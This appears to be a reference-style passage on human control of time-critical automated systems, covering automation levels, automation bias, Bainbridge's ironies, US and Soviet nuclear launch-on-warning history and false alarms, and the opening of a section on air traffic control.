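# Human control in time-critical systems: nuclear launch, air traffic, railways, naval air defence and exchanges

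## What it means for a person to stay in control of a fast process

Human control of time-critical systems is a subject in human factors engineering, the study of how people and machines work together. It concerns how people divide decisions between themselves and machines when there are only seconds or minutes to respond. These decisions include whether to launch nuclear missiles on a warning of attack, how to keep aircraft apart, when to brake a train, whether a warship should fire at an approaching aircraft, and when to stop trading on an exchange. For decades, engineers and officials have proposed handing some of these decisions over to machines completely. Others have refused, accepted only part of a proposal, or agreed and later changed their minds.

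### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first usable signal and the last moment at which an action still works. A signal is usable only once someone can tell it from noise, and the last moment to act comes well before the accident. If a train at its current speed would reach an obstacle in 60 seconds, and it needs the distance it would cover in 40 of those seconds to stop, the driver has 20 seconds to start braking.

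Four steps use up the available time: detecting the signal, assessing what it means, deciding what to do, and acting. In 1976, Curry and Gai split the response to a system failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it, a division cited by MITRE, a US research organisation. By Curry and Gai's account, errors enter at each stage when the operator misunderstands how the system works.

If a person has 60 seconds to respond to a signal and needs 10 to detect it, 20 to assess it, 15 to decide and 5 to act, 10 seconds are left over. If the window shrinks to 30 seconds, the same person is 20 seconds short and has to drop a step, give a step to a machine, or change the situation so that more time exists. Longer-range sensors and wider spacing between vehicles can provide that time. So can a safe state, a condition that operators can put the system into at any moment without causing serious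 harm, such as a stopped train.

Automating detection would save at most 10 seconds, and automating the decision at most 15. Only automating assessment could save enough time by itself, but assessment is also the step in which a person would discover that the alarm is false. The numbers are invented, but they show how a plan to save time can remove the human check.

The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) argued that the safety effects of automation depend on how much the time available exceeds the time people need to respond and recover. The council also warned that planning for the median response time can lead to very different conclusions from planning for the slowest. In the 60-second example, a person who spends 31 seconds on the assessment instead of 20 misses the deadline.

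### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a machine cannot act until a person approves the action, while with a human on the loop, it acts by itself as a person watches and can stop it. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) counts at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can operate in the second way, in a supervised autonomous mode meant for attacks that leave a person too little time to respond. The supervisor of such a weapon can hardly veto the first shot but can stop the ones that follow.

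The vocabulary dates back to at least 1965, when a NASA review of artificial intelligence sorted control systems by whether they had a human in the loop. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues for abandoning these terms. He objects that whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if the process is keeping speed and distance. He also objects that the terms set no standard for the quality of the person's involvement, so someone who presses "approve" without looking still counts as a human in the loop.

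Scharre and Horowitz answer the first complaint by arguing that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. Naming the task does not address the second complaint, but the time budget helps, because a veto has a time budget too. If a machine announces its intended action and waits 10 seconds, a person who needs 20 seconds to assess the situation is only nominally on the loop.

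### Scales of automation

Between full manual control and full automation lie many intermediate arrangements. The best-known attempt to grade them goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an earlier study of air traffic control, reprinted a later version of Sheridan's ten levels, which in paraphrase are these:

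| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer offers a shortlist |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation once the person approves |
| 6 | The computer goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always reports |
| 8 | The computer acts, and reports if the person asks |
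| 9 | The computer acts, and its program determines whether it reports |
| 10 | The computer acts without reference to the person |

For fast processes, the important step is from level 5 to level 6. If the person runs out of time, nothing happens at level 5, but the machine acts at level 6. Two systems with the same screen and the same operator can differ only in this default, which determines what happens whenever the operator is slow, absent or confused.

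A single scale of automation cannot show that a system is highly automated for one task and much less so for another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore graded four stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. These correspond closely to detect, assess, decide and act. A radar station might automate the first stage almost entirely and leave the third to an officer. Two years earlier, the National Research Council had proposed a similar split, with the rule that the more uncertain and risky a decision's consequences are, the less the choice should be automated. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller is predictable enough to automate, but sending a pilot an instruction is less predictable because the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to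 comply.

The level of automation also doesn't settle whether the operator or the machine prevails when they disagree. *Flight to the Future* distinguishes autonomy, the capacity to carry on without further input, from authority, the power to do things that the operator cannot override. On the Airbus 320, the computers keep the aircraft within set flight limits, which pilots can exceed only by switching certain computers off. On the Boeing 777, the crew can override the equivalent limits. Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions, so a designer can aim for a high degree of both.

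The scales are useful as descriptions but have done worse at predicting how well people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human-automation interaction, report a frustrating gap between what such models predict and what operators of complex systems do.

### The basic trade-off

A person may act too late. A machine may act when it should not. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, showed how to compare the two by expected value, using each side's rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of each result, and the prior probability that something is really wrong. In a simplified form, giving the decision to the machine pays when

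p × L × C(late) > (1 − p) × W × C(wrong)

p is the chance that a given alarm is real. L is the extra share of real alarms on which the person acts too late, compared with the machine, and C(late) is the loss from each such delay. W is the share of false alarms on which the machine acts but the person would not, and C(wrong) is the loss from each wrong action. The left side is the expected loss from late human action, and the right side is the expected loss from extra wrong machine actions.

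Suppose one alarm in 100 is real, the person is too late for 20 percent of the real ones and the machine for none, and the machine wrongly acts on an extra 1.5 percent of the false ones. Averaged over all alarms, the expected harm from the person's lateness is then 0.002 times the harm of one late action, and the expected harm from the machine's extra errors is about 0.015 times the harm of one wrong action. Automation is therefore better only if a late action does more than about seven times as much harm as a wrong one. This condition is easily met where a late action means a collision and a wrong one means a needless stop. If only one alarm in 10,000 is real, the required ratio rises to about 750. The rarer the real danger, the stronger the case for leaving the decision to a person, provided that a wrong action does serious harm.

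The formula gives only a rough estimate. The National Research Council warned that human error rates depend heavily on context and that software reliability is very hard to estimate. It added that no analyst would have predicted that a construction worker with a digger would cut the power to New York's approach control centre. Expected value is also only one possible criterion, and people who face an irreversible mistake may reasonably give the worst case more weight than the average. The formula also treats the two error rates as separate, but they are linked when a person reviews a machine's output.

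### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. It produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction from it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a test of both with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments could not. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They made these errors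 even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, believing that it caught about 81 percent of events when it caught 94 percent.

Yet the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided group. The aid improved people's average accuracy but made them much less accurate when it failed, which are the cases that matter if their job is to catch the machine's mistakes.

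Expertise gives only partial protection against wrong advice, so the problem is not confined to students in a laboratory. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. The experimenters had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the figures do not carry over to clinics. Other experiments have found much smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public and counted how often people abandoned their own identification to follow incorrect advice. The rate was 9.0 percent in one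 sample and 3.9 percent in the other, and the design could not detect errors of omission.

Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on machines. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with computers, cites experiments in which it increased reliance and others in which it reduced it. Effort also seems to matter. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

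### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why supervision fails, is older than most of these experiments. Its starting point is that designers who automate everything they can leave the operator two jobs, watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring automated processes. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. A deeper problem is that if designers chose the computer because it weighs more factors faster than a person can, the person cannot check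 its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Taking over is also difficult. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one, and will have to take control when something unusual has gone wrong. It also takes time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually run plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who must step in within seconds has no time to do this. Her final irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

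Her examples come mainly from process plants, where hours can pass without incident, so the argument about attention applies less to people who stay busy. The argument about skill applies more widely. The National Research Council's 1998 study combined the skill argument with the time budget in a model of air traffic control that it called plausible but hypothetical. In the model, automation lets aircraft fly closer together, which leaves less time to respond after a failure. It also erodes controllers' skill and possibly their awareness, so they need more time to respond.

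Bainbridge favoured automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. For slower failures, operators' practised reflexes can "buy time" for thought.

### Three outcomes and five questions

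A proposal to automate a fast decision may end in refusal, limitation or reversal. Refusal means that the machine is never given the decision. Limitation means that it takes over some stages, perhaps detection and analysis, while a person keeps the others. Reversal means that the machine made the decision in real operation until people took it back. These outcomes are different kinds of evidence, though popular accounts tend to describe all three as "humans stayed in control". A reversal is based on experience with the working machine, while a refusal is based on a forecast that nobody can later check against the machine's actual performance. A project that ended because the money ran out or the software did not work may also be mistaken for a refusal on principle.

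Automation that people adopt and keep is easy to forget. *Flight to the Future* points out that once a machine has fully performed a function for long enough, people stop thinking of it as automation, as with the electric starter motor that replaced the hand crank in cars. A collection of famous refusals to give machines authority would therefore exaggerate how often people refuse, so a fair comparison has to include cases in which the machine got the authority.

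Five questions make cases from such different fields comparable. Which decision is at stake, and which of its stages? How much time is there, and how much of it do the steps use up? Who wanted to automate, and for what gain? Who stopped or limited the plan, and by what power (a law, a budget, a union, a regulator, a commander)? And what can the person actually do? Job titles are a poor guide to that last question. It is better to ask what the operator can see, how many seconds remain once the information appears on the screen, whether the controls can still change the result, and what the machine does if the operator does nothing. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which classifies the ways human-in-the-loop arrangements fail, finds that the causes often lie outside the person's control and warns against laws that make that person a scapegoat.

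## Nuclear launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack and before any warhead has exploded. The United States developed this ability between 1959 and 1979, mainly to protect its land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which sit in fixed silos that an enemy can target. If the missiles launch in time, the incoming warheads hit empty silos. But nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so a launch on a false warning would start a nuclear war. Officials also spoke of "launch under attack", sometimes meaning a launch that waits for firmer evidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified papers.

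### The American loop

A Soviet ICBM would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the country would have used that time. Infrared satellites detect the rockets' hot exhaust shortly after launch, and ground radars later detect the missiles. The satellites and radars respond to different physical effects, so something that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

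The data go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, where computers analyse them and officers judge whether an attack is under way. NORAD sends its results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and the ICBMs; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland. All three also receive some of the satellite and radar data directly, so their officers can compare them with NORAD's results.

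If the data look threatening, the officers confer by telephone. A missile display conference links the duty officers at the command posts. A threat assessment conference adds senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and starts measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference adds the president, who alone can order a launch. Crews at the silos then decode the order, check that it is authentic and fire. Machines handle detection and much of the analysis, but there is a human in the loop because a launch requires the president's order.

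For an ICBM attack in the 1970s, the clock would have run roughly like this:

| Event | Minutes before impact |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 25 to 30 |
| Northern radars confirm it | about 15 |
| Last useful moment for the president's order | about 7 |

The last figure is based on a 1975 estimate by the RAND research organisation that Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBMs, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. A president who acted on the satellites alone would have had about 20 minutes. If he waited for the radars, about eight minutes would have remained for assessing the attack, holding the conference, reaching him and deciding. Waiting for this second sensor, the main protection against a false alarm, would therefore have taken more than half of the time.

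These estimates are uncertain. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, thought that transmitting and carrying out an order would take 15 minutes, which would have left no time after radar confirmation. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of launch on warning, told the National Security Archive that the analysts were wrong and a launch took three minutes at most.

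An attack from submarines could leave far less time. In 1981, Pentagon analysts examined a hypothetical attack in which missiles struck the American command system 3.5 minutes after the first one emerged from the sea. They found no combination of equipment and procedures fast enough to assess the warning, get a decision and send out the order.

### How the capability grew

In June 1959, Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor, briefed President Eisenhower on infrared sensors that could give enough warning to fire American missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them. A year later, the National Security Council's planning board objected that missiles, unlike bombers, cannot turn back after being launched on a warning. The board also doubted that the planned warning systems would be reliable enough to justify a launch.

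Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, seems to have been ambivalent about launch on warning. In 1961 he assured a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, hold a conference, send an order, and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. Yet when General Bernard Schriever argued that new infrared satellites would make launch on warning possible, McNamara was furious, according to a witness. He said that the country would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived. In 1962 he ruled against deploying the satellites, citing their cost, their overlap with other systems and the protection that hardened silos gave.

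The United States still acquired the components it needed to launch on warning. Later in 1962, the air force began to deploy Minuteman missiles, which could leave their silos within about 30 seconds. Infrared satellites entered service in the early 1970s. Blair recalls practising launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, so crews were rehearsing it several years before the nuclear war plan contained a special option for it.

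Among the declassified American papers, the closest to a proposal for an automatic response dates from 1968. SAC planners feared that Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to stop the missiles from taking off. They considered a "fire on warning" doctrine the best military answer, but politically unacceptable. The National Security Archive suggests that the political objection was to reducing the president's control. The planners hoped that objections would fade as warning systems improved and officials streamlined top-level decision procedures. They also saw a need for shorter launch times and for changes to safety rules and crew checklists. They did not propose that a computer should give the order, but shortening every human step until a launch follows directly from a warning may have much the same result.

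Advocates wanted speed because it would save the missiles and let them strike targets such as Soviet bomber bases before those bases could do more harm. Above all, it might deter an attack. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defence secretary, argued in the early 1970s that the mere ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". For this to work, the other side only has to think a launch is possible. In 1975, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep the Soviet Union guessing, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, added that it did no harm to appear irrational.

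Paul Nitze, a veteran official who took a hard line on the Soviet Union, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but he thought that the vulnerability of the silos might force the United States into it. Officials remained nervous about publicity, and the deputy defence secretary cancelled an air force plan to demonstrate the idea by firing a Minuteman missile from a California test base in response to a satellite warning. On 1 October 1979, a launch-under-attack option that used only Minuteman missiles entered the war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP).

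### Odom's memorandum and the case for keeping the option

Two days later, at four in the morning, the Pentagon's command centre connected William Odom, an army officer on the White House staff, to a threat assessment conference. One of three west-coast radars indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, that he had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted impact time passed. The object was part of a rocket falling out of orbit. Odom wrote that he could have put Brzezinski and the president on the line at once, but they would have had only uncertain data.

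Five days after that call, Odom asked Brzezinski to have the new option withdrawn. In *Launch From Under Attack* (1979), he objected that the warning system could not reliably tell the government that its ICBMs were under attack, and that an enemy would probably attack and disable the system. The option was also aimed at empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets, and he could not see what this would achieve "beyond provoking a major Soviet response". He argued that if the president then ordered one of the larger attacks in the war plan a few minutes later, the explosions from the first strike would destroy many of the warheads in the second. He added that if the option leaked, it would contradict the professed policy of controlling escalation and look like an admission of strategic weakness.

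Only the first of these objections concerns false alarms. The second and third would hold even if the warning were perfectly accurate, so the memorandum makes a stronger case than a call for better sensors would. Even so, it probably went no further than Brzezinski.

Pentagon analysts had already warned in 1978 that the president and every possible successor would need to know the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to decide in very little time. A president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, they wrote, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". They also recognised the main benefit, that a credible option would leave Soviet leaders unsure whether a first strike could succeed. Brown, by then defence secretary, backed the option as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence, not as a substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable.

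President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13), issued in 1981, kept this ambiguity. Under the directive, the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but had to leave Soviet planners highly uncertain about how it would respond. It also had to be ready to launch its bombers on warning, because it could recall them. This compromise has some logic, since the country could gain deterrence from an option it hoped never to use. But it also meant that missiles, crews and procedures had to be ready to launch on warning every day, even when a warning was false.

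### The alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a month after Odom's memorandum, software for testing NORAD's computers sent a simulated Soviet attack to the live warning screens. The screens showed 1,400 missiles. Wright (2015) stresses in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that they resembled an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and ICBMs. Investigators could never reproduce the failure. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors refused for lack of funds.

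NORAD alerted its interceptors, and ten fighters took off. The airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without him on board. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference.

In an explanation to Carter, which Odom forwarded under the title *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Brown credits the direct links from the sensors. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and in the Pentagon saw evidence that was inconsistent with a real attack. The warning satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and working radars detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. Brown says the conference judged the warning false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's final assessment at eight minutes.

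Accounts also differ on how far the alert went. Kimball (2019), an arms-control advocate, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told the president that no nuclear-armed aircraft took part and that nobody ordered nuclear forces to a higher alert. Brown had reason to be reassuring, but he was writing secretly to the president within days of the event, so his account deserves more weight.

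### The alarms of May and June 1980

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next alarms. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was in the equipment that prepared these messages, and it began randomly replacing zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing wrong, and NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending.

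On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody raised an alert. At about 2:25 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, it showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. Within about two minutes of the first display, SAC's duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start their engines. The screen cleared and the crews shut down their engines, but then the screen showed 2,020 ICBMs. Twelve minutes into the incident, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 submarine-launched missiles, and later 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

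Officers in all the command posts concluded that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts had different numbers. Yet ten minutes after calling a missile display conference, the Pentagon duty officer raised it to a threat assessment conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officer did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the higher conference had its own checklist, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already judged the data false. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

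Three days later, NORAD put its computers back into the same configuration to find the fault, and it returned. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, and crews started their engines again. NORAD formally rejected the warning within four minutes, but SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes. Afterwards NORAD changed the format of the test message and installed a display of its outgoing data. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

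The best-known story of the period concerns one of these alarms and comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defence secretary. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection places the calls in November 1979, while Kimball and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* place them on 3 June 1980. Gates blamed a military exercise tape, which fits November, but the hour and the number of missiles fit June much better.

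### How close did the alarms come to war?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly evaluated the computers' errors and prevented any irrevocable action. Huessy, a defence consultant who supports the ICBM force, agrees in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, calling claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated. He points out that no missile attack conference has ever been held, that policy requires confirmation from two kinds of sensors, and that American forces can always wait before responding.

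Brown was less comfortable in private, telling Carter in *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the situation was "very serious" and that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He still trusted the human safeguards, but feared that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, Congress's auditors at the GAO blamed poor management and inadequate computers, a much broader problem than one faulty chip.

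Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that luck played a larger part than officials admit. If a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis, he suggests, nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done worse. In 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. A US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

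Pavel Podvig (2023), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the June alarms minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*. He finds no good reason for either of the conferences on 3 June, since the sensors showed no attack and NORAD had said so. He also finds it hard to justify sounding the alarm for bomber crews on 6 June, when everyone knew that the system was producing errors. In his view, the officers followed their checklists, which were written on the assumption that a Soviet attack could come at any minute and gave them no option to distrust the screen. He therefore doubts that keeping a human in the loop guarantees much. The same doubt applies to current pledges to keep AI out of nuclear decisions.

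The two sides are partly answering different questions. The June alarms stopped well short of a launch. The president was not yet involved, and the sensor data conflicted with what the screens showed from the start. This is good evidence against the most dramatic accounts, but weaker evidence that the safeguards would hold in a crisis, because none of these alarms occurred in one. The officers also owed much of their success to sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. If they had had only NORAD's processed display, they would have had to rely on strange numbers and telephone calls.

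### Petrov and the Soviet alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported an American missile launch to a warning centre near Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge. Reports of four more launches followed. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a tense period in which the United States was preparing to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe in response to new Soviet missiles. The Pershings could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, compared with the 15 to 30 minutes' warning Soviet systems could give of an American attack.

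Petrov judged the warning false. According to Physics Today, he later said his main reason was that the United States would start a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system. Ground radar showed nothing unusual, but it could have detected the missiles only some minutes after the satellites did, so at first he had to rely on his judgment about how a war would start. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected off clouds.

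Petrov could neither order nor veto a launch, so the popular claim that he personally prevented a nuclear war overstates his role. His task was to report what the system showed, and Soviet procedure required further confirmation and decisions by the top leadership. Historians disagree about what those leaders would have done with a warning. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet plans as the sensors improved, while Podvig maintains that the Soviet Union had no such posture and would have waited for nuclear explosions on its territory.

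Petrov's reasoning was sound, but it would not have caught every false alarm. An officer who applied the same rule to the American screens of November 1979, which showed 1,400 missiles, would have had good reason to believe the attack was real. The second source of data showed that the alarm was false.

### How likely is a warning to be real?

The chance that a warning is real depends on how often attacks happen as well as on how good the sensors are. Suppose a system produces two false alarms a year, a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, and the sensors never miss an attack. Over 1,000 years, officers would see 2,000 false warnings and one real one, so the chance that any one warning is real would be 1 in 2,001, or about 0.05 percent.

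Now add a second sensor that also detects every real attack but shares only one in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. Over the same 1,000 years, two false alarms would pass both checks, along with the one real attack:

1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 1/3

When the second sensor confirms a warning, the warning is hundreds of times more likely to be real, but two out of three confirmed warnings would still be false. For 99 percent of confirmed warnings to be real, only about one in 200,000 false alarms could appear on both sensors.

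Nobody knows the rate of attacks, but past records give some idea of how often false alarms occur. In 1979 Odom wrote that the lowest level of missile alert reached the White House two or three times a year. Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980, only one of which involved real missiles, fired in a Soviet training exercise.

The result depends heavily on how independent the sensors are. The McDonnell Douglas analysts called the chance of matching false alarms from two different systems "infinitesimal", which may be true of the sensors themselves. But sensors can share a computer, a communications line or a test program further along. If they share one false alarm in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the chance that a confirmed warning is real drops from a third to about 5 percent.

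A crisis changes the figures in the other direction. If officers believe an attack has become as likely as once in ten years, the same confirmed warning looks about 98 percent certain. They may be right, but if they overestimate the danger, they will trust a false alarm they would have dismissed in a quiet week, which is what worries Sagan.

### Submarines and the option to wait

Better sensors help an official decide before the deadline, but survivable forces, meaning weapons that an enemy cannot destroy in a first strike, can remove it. A missile in a silo is usable only until the incoming warhead arrives, while a submarine hidden at sea can still fire hours or days later. If the aim is to be able to retaliate, a president with such forces no longer has to decide within the flight time of a Soviet missile. The president can wait to see whether any warheads explode, which is the only confirmation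 of an attack that a computer fault cannot produce.

Bombers also give officials more time to decide, because they can be called back if the alarm proves false. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) describes a procedure, approved by Eisenhower in 1958, under which bombers could fly to holding points near Soviet territory but go no further without a second order. Taking off carries some risk, because the other side may see it as preparation for an attack, but it is far closer to a safe state than launching a missile.

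Given these alternatives, RAND's analysts concluded in 1975 that saving the ICBMs was not important enough to require a decision to launch under attack. Officials kept the option anyway, partly because war planners wanted to hit certain Soviet forces quickly. The planners also worried that after an attack on Washington and the communications network, a president might be unable to send orders, which would leave the surviving submarines of little use. Nitze feared a more political danger, according to *The Nitze Scenario*. If Soviet missiles could destroy the Minutemen, a president might have to choose between surrender and an exchange that would destroy cities, and simply knowing this might embolden the Soviet Union.

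The option outlasted the Cold War. As a candidate, George W. Bush said that keeping so many weapons on high alert could create "unacceptable risks", and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. Neither changed the posture in office. The National Security Archive suggests they may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon. Bush also faced a legal obstacle because, according to Burr, Congress had since 1996 prohibited the executive branch from taking the missiles off alert on its own.

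### Perimeter

Soviet leaders worried that an American strike would kill them and cut their communications before they could respond, so in the 1980s they introduced Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation after such a strike. According to the National Security Archive, Perimeter could work only under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers deep underground could then launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the ICBMs in their silos.

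Perimeter transmitted the orders and checked at least some of the conditions automatically, but the officers had to launch the command rockets. This makes it a semi-automatic system with a human in the loop. It is less certain how much of a check the officers provided, because they would have been cut off from their superiors, with evidence of nuclear explosions and a set procedure to follow. Blair was uneasy that the system left launch orders to so few people and so much automation.

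David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes a more extreme idea, a fully automatic system in which computers would have ordered retaliation without any officers. Hoffman says Soviet planners considered this version but chose the crew in the bunker instead. If he is right, this is the clearest refusal of full automation in this field. But the evidence comes largely from people who worked inside the Soviet system, and the Russian government has not released the documents that could show who refused and why.

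Perimeter may also have made a hasty launch less tempting. Leaders who trust a system to retaliate after their deaths have less reason to act on an uncertain warning, as do leaders who expect their submarines to survive. The danger is that an accident and a communications failure could together have met Perimeter's conditions for retaliation when there was no war. Only the officers in the bunker could then have stopped a launch.

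### Is a president with minutes to decide in control?

In the strict sense, the American president is in control, because no adviser or computer can launch the missiles without his order. The default is not to launch, and a president who distrusts the warning can refuse to give the order.

Choosing well is harder, because a president would have only three to seven minutes to decide, by Gates's estimate. He would depend on other people's summary of data he could not check, and on options planners had written long before. Brzezinski, in *JCS Briefings*, warned Carter that the war plan was rigid and left him little choice in a major conflict. Odom (1979), in *The Targeting Study Desired Outcomes*, compared the posture to that of 1914, with one big, irreversible war plan. Even briefings held before a crisis could leave gaps in a president's knowledge. After Carter took part in a discussion at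 the Pentagon's command centre, Odom (1978), in *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit*, noted that the president seemed unaware of some weaknesses of the warning satellites.

A single recommended option makes this worse. If an adviser tells the president that the missiles will be lost unless he launches them within four minutes, refusing looks like choosing to lose them. During the false alarm that Gates described, Brzezinski was convinced, before he had spoken to Carter, that the country had to hit back, so Carter would have heard the warning and the recommendation in the same call.

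The president has the most control when he does not have to act on a warning. That depends less on the quality of his warning display than on having submarines at sea and being able to get orders to them after an attack. No president has had to test this control during a warning. Duty officers and their commanders made the decisions in 1979 and 1980, and they could reverse their mistakes, such as sending up a command aircraft or starting bomber engines.

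## Air traffic controllers and the plan to automate their job

Air traffic controllers, like the duty officers at the missile warning posts, can usually correct a mistake, but only in the few minutes before two aircraft get too close for a new instruction to help. In 1981 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, described a system in which computers would make most of the control decisions for routine flights. The plan ended in 1994, and people still make those decisions.

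### Keeping aircraft apart

En route controllers handle aircraft that are cruising between airports. Each team looks after a block of airspace called a sector. One controller watches the radar and talks to the pilots, and a colleague often handles flight plans and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. Controllers must keep a minimum distance between aircraft, called separation, which is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally. Aircraft may pass closer than that only if they are separated vertically, typically by 1,000 feet, or by 2,000 feet at high altitudes in the 1980s.

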